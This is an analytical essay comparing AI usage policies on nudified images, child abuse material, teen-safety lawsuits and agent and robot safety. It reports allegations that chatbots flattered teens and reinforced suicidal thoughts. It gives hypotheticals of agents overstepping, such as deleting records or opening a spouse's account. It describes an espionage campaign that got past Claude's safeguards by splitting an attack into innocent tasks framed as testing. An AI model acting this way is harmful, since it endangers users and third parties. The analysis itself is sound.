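xAI restricted the feature in stages. In the second week of January it limited image generation and editing. By Tuesday 13 January, The Telegraph had found that Grok was censoring its responses to prompts such as "put her in a bikini". On Wednesday the company announced that it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) adds that the block applied to all users on X, including paying subscribers.

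The announcement dealt with the Grok account on X, and reporters at The Verge could still make revealing images in the separate Grok app that evening. But the announcement was clearer about bikinis than xAI's list of prohibited uses. xAI mentioned them when describing the block, whereas readers of the list had to work out whether an image of someone in a bikini was pornographic.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before the announcement. The investigation may have sped up the block, but xAI had already begun to limit the tool and was also under pressure from journalists and campaigners. Open Terms Archive found that X has since added seven references to "content harmful to children" to one of its documents.

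The policy did little to help the people in the pictures, because a woman whose photograph someone else uploads is not a party to xAI's contract with that user. Belanger reports that asking Grok to delete a fake nude could even hurt a victim's position by forcing her to sue in a court of Musk's choosing. Presumably the request would count as using the service and therefore as accepting its terms.

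### xAI's revised wording

xAI now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI. The version that took effect on 14 August 2026 prohibits "Undressing or nudifying real persons" and otherwise altering someone's image or likeness to show them in "an intimate or sexual context" (SpaceXSI (2026) keeps the older rule on pornographic likenesses as well). Putting a stranger in a bikini is much more clearly "undressing" than pornography, so the new item settles most of the doubt.

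ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* had recorded the clause by 12 July, a month before that version took effect. The January 2025 policy doesn't include it. The scandal is the most likely reason for adding the clause, although these dates don't rule out that it was added before the scandal. ConductAtlas also calls the provision common and counts it on 238 of 343 platforms. But one of the provisions it uses for comparison is Character.AI's ban on defamatory content, so the count doesn't show how many companies specifically mention faked nudes.

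The introduction to xAI's policy also now refers to "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities", so users can no longer defend an image by arguing that it is legal. The company now prohibits removing watermarks that show an image's origin and running websites that sell outputs violating its terms.

xAI may have loosened its rules with one edit in 2026. In 2025 the ban on pornographic likenesses was a separate rule with no exception for consent, so an adult performer who asked for an explicit picture of herself would have broken it. In 2026 xAI moved it under a general ban on violating a person's privacy or right to publicity. The performer can now argue that a picture she asked for doesn't violate her own rights, and Musk could say the same about the picture of himself in a bikini. But xAI may equally have meant each item under the general ban to apply in every case, since it introduces them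 with "including by".

### When developers named the harm

The table gives the earliest known date when each of four developers named sexual images of real people made without consent in its rules. It also gives a grade for how well each developer's earlier rules covered a faked nude.

| Developer | Named | Earlier wording | Prior coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2024 | Sexually explicit content; harassment | Covered by general wording |
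| xAI | January 2025, as pornographic likenesses; undressing by July 2026 | The 2025 rule, for the later clause | Named, if a nude is pornographic |
| OpenAI | July 2025 in image guidance; October 2025 in the usage policy | Sexually explicit or suggestive content | Covered by general wording |
| Anthropic | September 2025 or November 2026 | Humiliating individuals | Covered by general wording |

OpenAI first listed "Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII)" among examples of harmful content in its guidance for ChatGPT and Sora. Its usage policy that took effect on 29 October 2025 prohibited "non-consensual intimate content". The change from imagery to content probably extends the rule to sound and text. It would then cover an erotic story about a named colleague that someone has ChatGPT write and sends round the office without her consent. This matters more now that OpenAI has no general ban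 on adult content that would also prohibit such a story.

Anthropic's June 2024 policy did not use the term "non-consensual intimate imagery" (NCII). From November 2026, its policy will prohibit creating or distributing NCII, threatening to share it, and facilitating its creation, "including AI-generated material or tools designed to produce it". Since people use Claude mainly for text and code, the bans on threats and tools may matter more than the ban on images.

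A man who has Claude write a message threatening to send an ex-girlfriend's pictures to her employer would already have broken the 2024 ban on intimidating individuals. But a programmer who has Claude write the payment page for an app that undresses people in photographs creates no sexual content and humiliates nobody directly. In 2024, Anthropic's best argument against that use would have been its ban on facilitating "any illegal activity", which applies only where such an app is illegal. The use was therefore "covered only by a catch-all", so naming tools in the policy came closer to filling a real gap.

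### Sexual images of children

Anthropic and OpenAI both now say that their bans on child sexual abuse material include AI-generated material. The addition is almost redundant in a ban on creating such material, because anything a user makes with an AI system is AI-generated. It is more useful in a ban on distributing or promoting it, because someone might claim that a picture with no real child in it isn't abuse material.

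OpenAI prohibits CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". The word "portion" extends the ban to composites, such as an ordinary school photograph in which an AI system has changed only the child's clothes. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* uses the same phrase.

In June 2024 Anthropic prohibited CSAM and content that would "Fetishize minors". It now also prohibits sexualizing minors, and its item on CSAM includes "other sexually exploitative content involving minors". The new wording better fits images like those Grok produced of girls in minimal clothing. A user might dispute whether such a picture shows sexual abuse or a fetish, but would have more trouble denying that it sexualizes a child.

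### The EU ban of December 2026

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Every developer in the table will have named NCII, or something close to it, before the ban starts. Google did so almost two years ahead and OpenAI more than a year, so the start of the ban can't explain their wording. Anthropic's new policy takes effect 20 days before the ban, so it is plausible that the ban had some influence on it, particularly on the wording about tools. But if Anthropic's September 2025 version already included the term, at most the details were written in response to the law.

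### A total ban or a rule about consent

The two approaches cover different images, as the table shows. Adobe's guidelines (2026), for example, impose a total ban on "pornographic material or explicit nudity", regardless of who is in the picture.

| Policy | Invented adults having sex | Colleague's photo altered to a nude | Colleague's photo altered to a bikini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, 2026 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Only if it "harms others" |
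| Stability AI, 2025 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Only under general wording on privacy |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Not prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if it could pass as real |
| xAI, January 2025 | Not prohibited | Prohibited | Doubtful |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Not prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A total ban on explicit content stops a novelist from writing a harmless sex scene, but it can miss an edit that puts a real person in a bikini. Luma AI's *Content Policy* covers that edit better by prohibiting depictions of any real person in "a sexualised context" without explicit consent. "Sexualised" describes what the user has done to the person, so a picture can qualify without showing nudity.

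The main weakness of a consent rule is that developers cannot easily verify consent. If an image generator asks users to tick a box confirming that they have permission to undress someone in a photograph, most of those without permission will probably tick it anyway. The rule gives the company grounds to close their accounts later, but by then the pictures exist. ElevenLabs makes users read a script aloud before cloning a voice, and an image developer could similarly compare an uploaded photograph with a live picture of the user. This would let users alter photographs of themselves but not of anyone else, even a partner who had agreed.

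A yes-or-no check also can't record the limits of a person's consent. A woman may agree to let her boyfriend make a picture but not share it, or she may change her mind when they separate. Anthropic's rule covers sharing and threats to share as separate acts, so it can apply even to a picture she agreed to let him make.

A third approach prohibits sexual images of real people, whether or not they consent, but allows images of invented people. Musk described something similar when he said Grok was "supposed [to] allow upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", quoted in International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The developer then has to tell real people from imaginary ones, which is fairly easy when the user uploads a photograph but much harder when the user describes a colleague's hair, glasses and tattoo and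 asks for a woman who looks like that. The article's title indicates that xAI was still struggling to apply the distinction months after its pledge.

For tools that edit photographs, a flat ban on sexualising the person shown seems the best default. It denies some adult performers a legitimate use, but it doesn't rely on the uploader's word, and it doesn't restrict fiction. A total ban on explicit content is easier to justify where a system creates realistic people from text, because the developer often can't know whether someone is imaginary. It also suits a company like Adobe, whose customers mostly make other kinds of images. Even with a total ban, the developer needs a separate rule for real people, since much of what Grok's users did to women and girls involved no explicit content.

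## Minors, self-harm and companion chatbots

In the lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers, the victim is the user, and the families mostly deny that the teenager misused the chatbot. This differs from the Grok cases, in which people deliberately used the chatbot to undress women who were usually not users themselves. Older lists of prohibited uses already covered self-harm. OpenAI prohibited users from generating self-harm content in 2021, and in 2024 it told them not to use its service to harm themselves. But those rules govern what users do, and the families allege that the chatbot itself did harm by fostering distressed teenagers' dependence on it and reinforcing their worst thoughts.

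Better general wording would not have solved this problem. Suppose a policy has a clause as broad as "any use that harms anyone is prohibited". A thirteen-year-old asks a chatbot for help with an essay on friendship, and over several weeks its replies convince her that her friends despise her. She has been harmed, but asking for help with an essay isn't a harmful use in any ordinary sense. If the clause restricts anyone here, it restricts her, because she is the user.

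### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to a companion chatbot made by Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both founders.

Garcia alleged that the chatbot had enticed her son into sexualised exchanges, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) adds that her lawyers accused Character.AI of having few, if any, ways to protect him or to alert an adult to what he was discussing. She also said the company had designed the chatbot mainly for sexual roleplay, although it presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist.

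The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. She also treated the app as a "product", according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). This allowed Garcia to claim strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a dangerous defect without proof that it was careless. Such a case depends mainly on how the company designed the app and less on what the user typed.

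Google and the founders also had to stay in the case. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, reports that the judge thought Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. These rulings decided whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so none of them is a finding about what happened to Setzer.

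There may never be such a finding, because all the defendants have agreed to settle, as a court filing disclosed on 7 January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

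### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT's replies isolated Adam from his family, discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt, and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's first response, which offered sympathy and said the company was reviewing the filing. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did,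 and that the self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The organisation advised the family's lawyers, so its account is one-sided.

OpenAI answered in court that November. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, for example that he was creating a character.

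Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times over several months and still produce other replies that make things worse. A jury would have to read the conversations in order, and would still find it hard to say what Adam would have done without them.

A jury may not hear the Raines' case for some time. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the case to eleven others against OpenAI and paused all twelve until a coordinating trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it.

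The lawyers who asked for the cases to be joined identify features of ChatGPT as defects, including a memory that accumulates intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and constant availability. None of these is a use, so a user can't follow or break a rule against excessive flattery by the chatbot. Likewise, the seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, but none is for a breach of the usage policy.

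The cases also involve adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the five people who died in the eight cases the lawyers first described: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Rules for teenagers would have applied to the two youngest.

### When the prohibition becomes a defence

Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI's defense in the Raine case relied on "misuse" and on limits to its liability. The company argued that Adam had broken its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

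The rules support that argument if read literally, but a rule against harming yourself is most plausibly meant to protect people in Adam's position. In Fuller's example, a judge must decide whether to fine a passenger for dozing off in a station, but that rule was at least meant to keep the station usable for others. Adam broke a rule meant to protect him, so treating his distress as a breach of contract defeats the rule's purpose.

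Prohibiting a specific harm can help a developer in a dispute with a user who breaks the rule, but it also makes it harder for the developer to claim that it didn't foresee the misuse. Courts in product liability cases commonly ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen a misuse. A company that names self-harm in its list of prohibited uses has shown in writing that it expected some people to use its product that way.

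A misuse defence would be weaker still on the facts alleged in a more recent case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI that autumn. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they describe him as a happy teenager with no history of mental illness who had used ChatGPT occasionally for homework, hiking routes and classic cars. In January he decided to read the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death.

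This is the family's account, and no court has tested it. If it is right, for most of that time Mathias did nothing that a list could sensibly prohibit, such as discussing the *Meditations*. The alleged harm came from the direction a long conversation took, and a reviewer who checked the early messages one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

### What OpenAI put in its policy and what it put elsewhere

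OpenAI's October 2025 policy was online less than six weeks after the Raines sued. It prohibits exposing minors to age-inappropriate content, promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to them, and shaming their bodies. It also prohibits dangerous challenges and sexual or violent roleplay involving minors. Despite the timing, the content of these items doesn't suggest that the lawsuit prompted them. None of them mentions a chatbot that encourages a teenager to depend on it or to keep secrets from his parents, which is much of what the Raines alleged.

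In the November 2026 version, OpenAI moved these items into a new subsection on teenagers' use of its products. OpenAI says it "clarified protections for children and teens", which is mostly accurate because every item has a close equivalent in the 2025 text. One edit goes beyond clarification. The 2025 version prohibited "dangerous challenges for minors", while the new one prohibits "promoting or facilitating" such challenges "to minors". A 15-year-old who asked ChatGPT to plan a dangerous dare for himself arguably broke the old rule. The new wording is aimed at whoever supplies the dare, which makes more sense in a rule meant to protect minors.

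OpenAI responded to the lawsuits mostly outside its usage policy. In late 2025 it revised its model specification. Under the revision, models should avoid immersive romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy with teenagers, even without graphic detail. They should also take extra care when discussing body image and eating with teenagers, and should not help them hide dangerous behaviour from their parents. These limits apply even if the user presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical, which addresses the workaround OpenAI said Adam Raine had used.

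OpenAI also changed its products. It announced a system to predict which accounts belong to minors and apply the teenage safeguards automatically. Parents can limit some features and get extra oversight of higher-risk topics, according to Fox News. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists smaller changes, such as turning off infinite scroll by default for teenagers in Sora. In August 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which combines stronger safeguards with parental controls.

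The table shows where OpenAI put some of its rules and safeguards.

| Rule or safeguard | Where it is | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual or violent roleplay involving minors | Usage policy | Users, including businesses |
| No immersive romantic roleplay with teenagers | Model specification | The model's replies |
| Predicting a user's age | Product | Which safeguards an account gets |
| Notices to parents about violent threats | Product | Linked family accounts |
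| Model instructions on romantic or violent roleplay | Guidance for developers | Apps built on the models |

A limit on what a model will answer can be much more cautious than a prohibition on users, because it withholds an answer without accusing anyone. Under a restriction announced in 2026, OpenAI stopped giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse for violence, even if the question "appears harmless", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A girl writing a detective story may therefore get no answer when she asks how to defeat a museum's alarm. But she hasn't broken the usage policy, which has no separate weapons rule for teenagers, so OpenAI has no reason to punish her.

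OpenAI made this change after Altman apologised for not alerting police to alarming chats connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company also tightened its rules for adults, particularly on reconstructing past mass attacks.

### Anthropic's rules on self-harm and eating disorders

Anthropic's current policy prohibits promoting, facilitating or glamorising suicide or self-harm, and gives "soliciting methods" as an example. A separate item covers promoting or facilitating eating disorders. A suicidal user who asks Claude about methods therefore breaks the policy, although one who only says she feels hopeless does not. The section has no exception for people in distress, whereas the section on hacking has one for security researchers.

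Another item in Anthropic's policy prohibits content that promotes harmful ideals of body weight or shape, including "critiquing people's bodies based on their size or shape". This rule applies at any age, while OpenAI explicitly prohibits body shaming only when the target is a minor. Its wording also covers a man who asks Claude for frank comments on his own photograph before a bodybuilding contest. Anthropic would probably allow this, since the item is about harmful ideals, but he would have to infer that.

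Some of Anthropic's rules for businesses fit the new cases better. A company that lets minors interact with Claude must follow extra guidelines, which Anthropic publishes in a separate support article. Every consumer-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. Anthropic also bans erotic chats for users of any age, so nobody may build a sexual companion on Claude.

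Disclosing that a chatbot is software would address only part of Garcia's complaint. It should stop a user from believing that a human therapist is typing, but people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is.

Two other items could apply to a company whose companion app keeps lonely users talking. One prohibits products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm". It would seldom apply, because such a company is trying to sell subscriptions, not hurt anyone. The other prohibits products that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions, even if no harm is intended. An app whose character begs a teenager at two in the morning not to log off could well fall under this second item.

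### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June. The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks.

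The states' legal claims are mainly about what OpenAI told its customers. In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) describe the central allegation: that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The states want civil penalties and orders to stop misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, and some also want OpenAI to delete personal information that they say it unlawfully collected from minors. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has age-specific protections many other AI products lack.

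Because of suits like these, a usage policy matters as a description of the product as well as a set of rules for users. OpenAI states in its policy that its services "are designed to prevent harm and support their well-being", where "their" refers to children and teenagers. A consumer protection lawyer could ask whether this claim is true. OpenAI kept it in the November 2026 version and added a more cautious one, that the company builds safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content.

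### Is a list of prohibited uses the right instrument?

Lists of prohibited uses mostly don't address harm done by a developer's own chatbot. OpenAI can't make ChatGPT less flattering by adding prohibitions for its users. The relevant decisions are in training, product design and the model specification. But a model specification usually gives users no contractual rights, and a company can publish a good one and still ship a model that doesn't follow it, so outsiders have to test how the model behaves on teenagers' accounts.

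A list of prohibited uses is more useful when another company builds the chatbot. If a start-up used OpenAI's models to offer 14-year-olds an AI boyfriend that is affectionate, never sexual, and acts upset when they go to bed, OpenAI could prohibit the app and cut off its customer's access. But OpenAI's current list doesn't clearly prohibit such an app. The item on roleplay covers only sexual or violent roleplay. The general ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might apply, but only if offering such affection counts as exploitation, and the start-up would say that it comforts lonely children. This use could therefore be graded no higher than "covered by general wording".

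OpenAI evidently knows about the risk. In March 2026 it released safety policies that developers can give to a model as instructions, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists "Romantic or violent roleplay" among their subjects. OpenAI describes the policies as a starting point, not a comprehensive definition of teen safety. As a result, the model specification and the guidance for developers cover romantic roleplay with minors, but the rules developers must follow do not. Adding the word "romantic" to the usage policy would close most of this gap, though OpenAI would need an exception for uses such as rehearsing the balcony scene from *Romeo and Juliet*.

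### Adults' privacy and teenagers' access to help

A developer that treats teenagers differently has to assess every user to identify them. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 adult users and 100,000 teenage users, and its age prediction is right 95% of the time for each group. It correctly identifies 95,000 teenagers, and the other 5,000 get the adult version. It also classes 50,000 adults as teenagers, so roughly a third of the people in the restricted version are adults.

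Adults mistaken for minors can complain that a company studied their conversations to guess their age. They lose more privacy if they have to send in an identity document to correct the mistake. Developers can reply that mistaking a child for an adult may put the child in danger, which is worse than denying an adult some content. That reply is fair for sexual or violent material. But the states suing OpenAI want the company to restrict children's access and also to collect less of their data. These demands partly conflict, because it is hard to keep children out without first identifying them.

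Developers can avoid part of the problem by using age checks only for rules that depend on age. A chatbot shouldn't encourage anyone to end their life or to hide their despair from their family, so a safeguard against that can apply to every account without estimating the user's age. It would also protect adults. Three of the five people whose deaths the lawyers first described in the California cases were adults.

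The other main objection is that strict rules may cut teenagers off from help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. Some of them may not have told anyone else. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the subject, or if they expect it to report them, they may say nothing. Notifying parents could also do more harm than good in some cases, such as when a boy's father beats him.

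The Habibs, by contrast, say ChatGPT never alerted Mathias's mother when he asked it directly about ending his life, 23 days before he died, while she was asleep in the same house. They want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until someone independent has verified that it is safe. Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bill that would bar minors from AI chatbots altogether.

A complete ban would prevent conversations like those the families describe, but it would also end helpful ones, and the lawsuits can't show how many of those there are. A narrower approach seems better, in which the chatbot can keep talking about distress, refuse anything that would help someone act on it, and involve an adult when the danger looks immediate, with some choice about which adult. OpenAI's limits on weapons information already work partly this way, because teenagers can still ask ChatGPT how to de-escalate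 violence, find support or reach a trusted adult.

Usage policies could make the same distinction. Anthropic and OpenAI could state that they won't treat a person's messages about their own suffering as a violation, even if those messages include a request the model has to refuse. The prohibition would still apply to someone who runs a forum encouraging others to hurt themselves, because closing that account protects people. Closing a suicidal teenager's account mainly ends a conversation in which he might still have accepted help.

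## AI agents that act on computers and machines

The families suing over chatbots allege that the systems caused harm that users never asked for. An agent can also cause unrequested harm to people who have never used it, such as the owner of a server it breaks into. The agent's model picks a step, such as opening a web page or running a command, and a program carries it out. The model then reads the result and picks the next step. The user may see only the first instruction and the final result.

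### Why rules about content fit actions badly

A reviewer can check a phishing email against a list of prohibited content. An agent's work is harder to check this way because steps that are harmless individually can do damage together. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive by deleting duplicates and anything nobody has opened for a year. The agent deletes the payroll records in one folder because another folder holds a copy. An hour later, it deletes that copy because nobody has opened it for over a year. The manager's instructions allowed both deletions, but together they erased the firm's payroll records.

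Usage policies mostly list wrongs such as fraud and harassment, so they barely cover harm that an agent causes by accident, when nobody has committed such a wrong. Accidents are also more likely in longer jobs. If an agent makes a harmful mistake once in every 1,000 steps on average, and the mistakes are independent, a 20-step job has about a 2% chance of including at least one, and a 1,000-step job has about a 63% chance. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gives Claude's "longer, more independent work" as a reason for adding new examples to the policy.

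Permission also matters more for actions than for texts. A consultant hired by a bank to test its defences may type the same commands as a thief, and the contract that authorizes the consultant's work may never be available to the agent.

### Computer intrusion in Anthropic's policy

In June 2024 Anthropic's policy had two general prohibitions on intrusion, both under privacy and identity. One banned compromising security or gaining unauthorised access to computers, "including spoofing and social engineering" (tricking people into giving access). The other banned violating the "security, integrity, or availability" of practically any device or network. The policy mentioned agents only in its disclosure rules, which required outward-facing agents to tell people they were dealing with an AI system.

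Anthropic gave intrusion its own section in its list of prohibited uses in September 2025. It explained that it had released agentic tools, including Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Computer Use, which operates a computer. It said these capabilities created risks of "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks". It also referred to its first threat intelligence report, from March 2025, which described misuse of Claude it had found.

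The table grades how well the 2024 policy covered four uses that the current section names.

| Use | Coverage in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Breaking into a company's email server | Named |
| Flooding a shop's website until it fails | Covered by general wording, as "availability" |
| Building a hidden access tool for someone else to install | Covered by general wording, if building it counts as compromising security |
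| Searching a stranger's server for flaws without entering it | Covered only by a catch-all, where the search is illegal |

Most of the section therefore clarified existing rules, and the last row comes closest to filling a gap in them. Someone who only searches for flaws hasn't yet accessed or damaged anything. But an agent that can examine thousands of servers overnight makes such searches much more worrying, because whoever receives the results can choose the weakest target.

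The section's original heading was "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems", according to *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The 2026 version adds "Without Authorization". This probably changed little, since Anthropic had already said in 2025 that it supported looking for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent. But the added words are useful because two of the eight current items, on malware and denial-of-service attacks, do not mention authorisation themselves. A shop that floods its own website to test how much traffic it can take could seem to break the rule on denial-of-service attacks, but the heading and the exception for security research both protect it. The 2024 items on intrusion had no such exception, so a tester hired by a bank to break into its systems could only argue that the rule was not meant for her.

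Users can easily evade a rule that depends on authorisation by lying. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The operators divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent, and presented the work as defensive testing.

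Anthropic's 2024 policy already explicitly prohibited unauthorised access, so the campaign didn't expose a gap in the list. It can't have prompted the new section either, because Anthropic announced the section in August 2025 and detected the campaign in mid-September, about when the section took effect. Better wording would hardly have helped, since the operators knew they had no permission and Claude had no reliable way to check. A check before access, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, suits this problem better because the company can examine the claim of authorisation once, outside the conversation.

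### The support article on agents

Alongside the 2025 revision, Anthropic published guidance on how its policy applies to agents. The March 2026 version, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), sorts its examples under four headings: surveillance and data collection, harmful content, large-scale abuse, and unauthorised access to systems. It calls them "non-exhaustive illustrations" and says more will follow as agents' capabilities develop. When Anthropic introduced the guidance, it said the guidance did not replace the usage policy.

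Several examples involve acts that are harmless when one person does them once. Reporting an abusive post is good behaviour, but the article prohibits using agents to "bulk report people, users, or content". It also prohibits spamming crisis helplines and manipulating online polls. It makes sense to regulate scale in agents, because filing 5,000 false complaints used to take a lot of time or many people. But the rule on bulk reporting has no exception for accurate reports, so a forum moderator who has an agent report 300 obvious spam accounts would break the rule as literally written.

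In another example, Anthropic's support article prohibits using an agent to open or change another person's account with their stored credentials, unless that person has authorised it. Suppose a man asks an agent in his browser to find a hotel receipt, and the agent uses his wife's saved password to open and search her email. The usage policy's item on unauthorised access covers access "through technical attacks or social engineering", and using a saved password is neither. The section probably still covers this case, because of its heading and the words "This includes", and so probably does the ban on accessing private data unlawfully, but the support article makes the prohibition much clearer.

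A company can also revise a support article more easily than a contract, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but customers may not notice the change. If a new example goes further than the policy, as the one on bulk reporting may, it is unclear whether customers have agreed to it. They have a good argument that they have not, because the company states in the article that it only illustrates the policy.

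### Who answers for an action that nobody ordered

The husband wanted to find a receipt and didn't tell the agent to use his wife's account. Most of Anthropic's prohibitions concern "using our products or services to" do something, which suggests a purpose. The 2026 policy separately makes users responsible for ensuring that agents they "build or deploy" comply with it, including when those agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems. The husband can therefore be responsible for the search even though he didn't request or want it.

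The rule is reasonable because the user decides which accounts an agent can reach, how much money it can spend and whether it must ask before acting. If users could avoid responsibility by giving vague instructions, some would tell an agent to "get the competitor's price list" and deliberately avoid asking how. Similarly, the law commonly holds employers liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work.

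Holding users responsible for an agent's actions is also less comfortable than holding employers responsible for their staff, because employers choose and train their staff, whereas Anthropic trained the model. A florist who asks an agent to compare wholesale prices can't know that it will try to guess a supplier's password, and Anthropic is much better placed to stop it. Her position is worse still if a stranger has hidden instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The stranger may have no contract with Anthropic, in which case the florist is the only person the policy binds.

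The rule seems fair for what users control, such as access and supervision, and much less fair for faults in the model. Anthropic could take this difference into account when it responds to a violation, since it may warn a user rather than close her account. But the policy doesn't list reasonable care as a defence. It also doesn't divide responsibility between the firm that builds an agent and the firm that deploys it. If a start-up builds a booking agent and a hotel puts it on its website, both firms appear to be responsible for everything the agent does.

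### Machines that move

Holding users responsible doesn't prevent accidents by itself. For machines, Anthropic has instead specified how users must run them. Its 2024 policy required expert review of some advice and decisions in fields such as health and finance, but had no equivalent for equipment. The 2026 version adds requirements for what Anthropic calls "High-risk Physical Actions". They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do at least one of six things:

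- move through places where people may be present, as vehicles, drones and mobile robots do
- apply enough force to injure someone nearby
- control dangerous energy or materials, such as high voltage or toxic chemicals
- act on the human body, for example by giving a drug
- control safety systems, such as fire suppression or locks that could trap a person
- run industrial processes where a fault could injure workers or the public

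Before connecting a model to such equipment, users should consider what could go wrong, how many people it could affect and how much control they would keep. They must then meet three requirements. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop, or hold a safe state, when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Any safety limits, such as those on speed or temperature, must come from the equipment or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output.

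Suppose a warehouse uses Claude to steer a robot that carries pallets along aisles where people are collecting goods. The robot fits two of the six descriptions because it moves through shared space and can crush someone. Anthropic's requirements don't apply to commands that a qualified person reviews first, such as routes that a qualified dispatcher checks before the robot sets off. But this robot changes its route every few seconds, so nobody can approve each movement. The warehouse gives a trained shift supervisor a view of the aisles and an emergency stop button.

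A robot that Claude controls needs a speed limit as well as a stop button. Suppose Claude sends the robot down an aisle at 3 metres per second and a worker steps out. The robot travels 6 metres in the two seconds the supervisor takes to react, then another 4.5 metres if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, for a total of 10.5 metres. If the motor controller caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, whatever speed Claude requests, the robot travels 3 metres before braking and about 1.1 metres afterwards, or about 4.1 metres in all. The cap works even if the supervisor is looking away or somebody has manipulated the model.

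If the warehouse loses its internet connection, the robot has to stop by itself or reach a safe state. For a robot on wheels, stopping is usually safe, unless it blocks a fire exit. A drone that stopped its motors would fall, and a pump that stopped delivering a drug might endanger the patient, which is presumably why Anthropic allows a safe state as an alternative. The rule doesn't clearly cover a slow connection, although a command from Claude that arrives four seconds late may send the robot into an aisle that is no longer empty.

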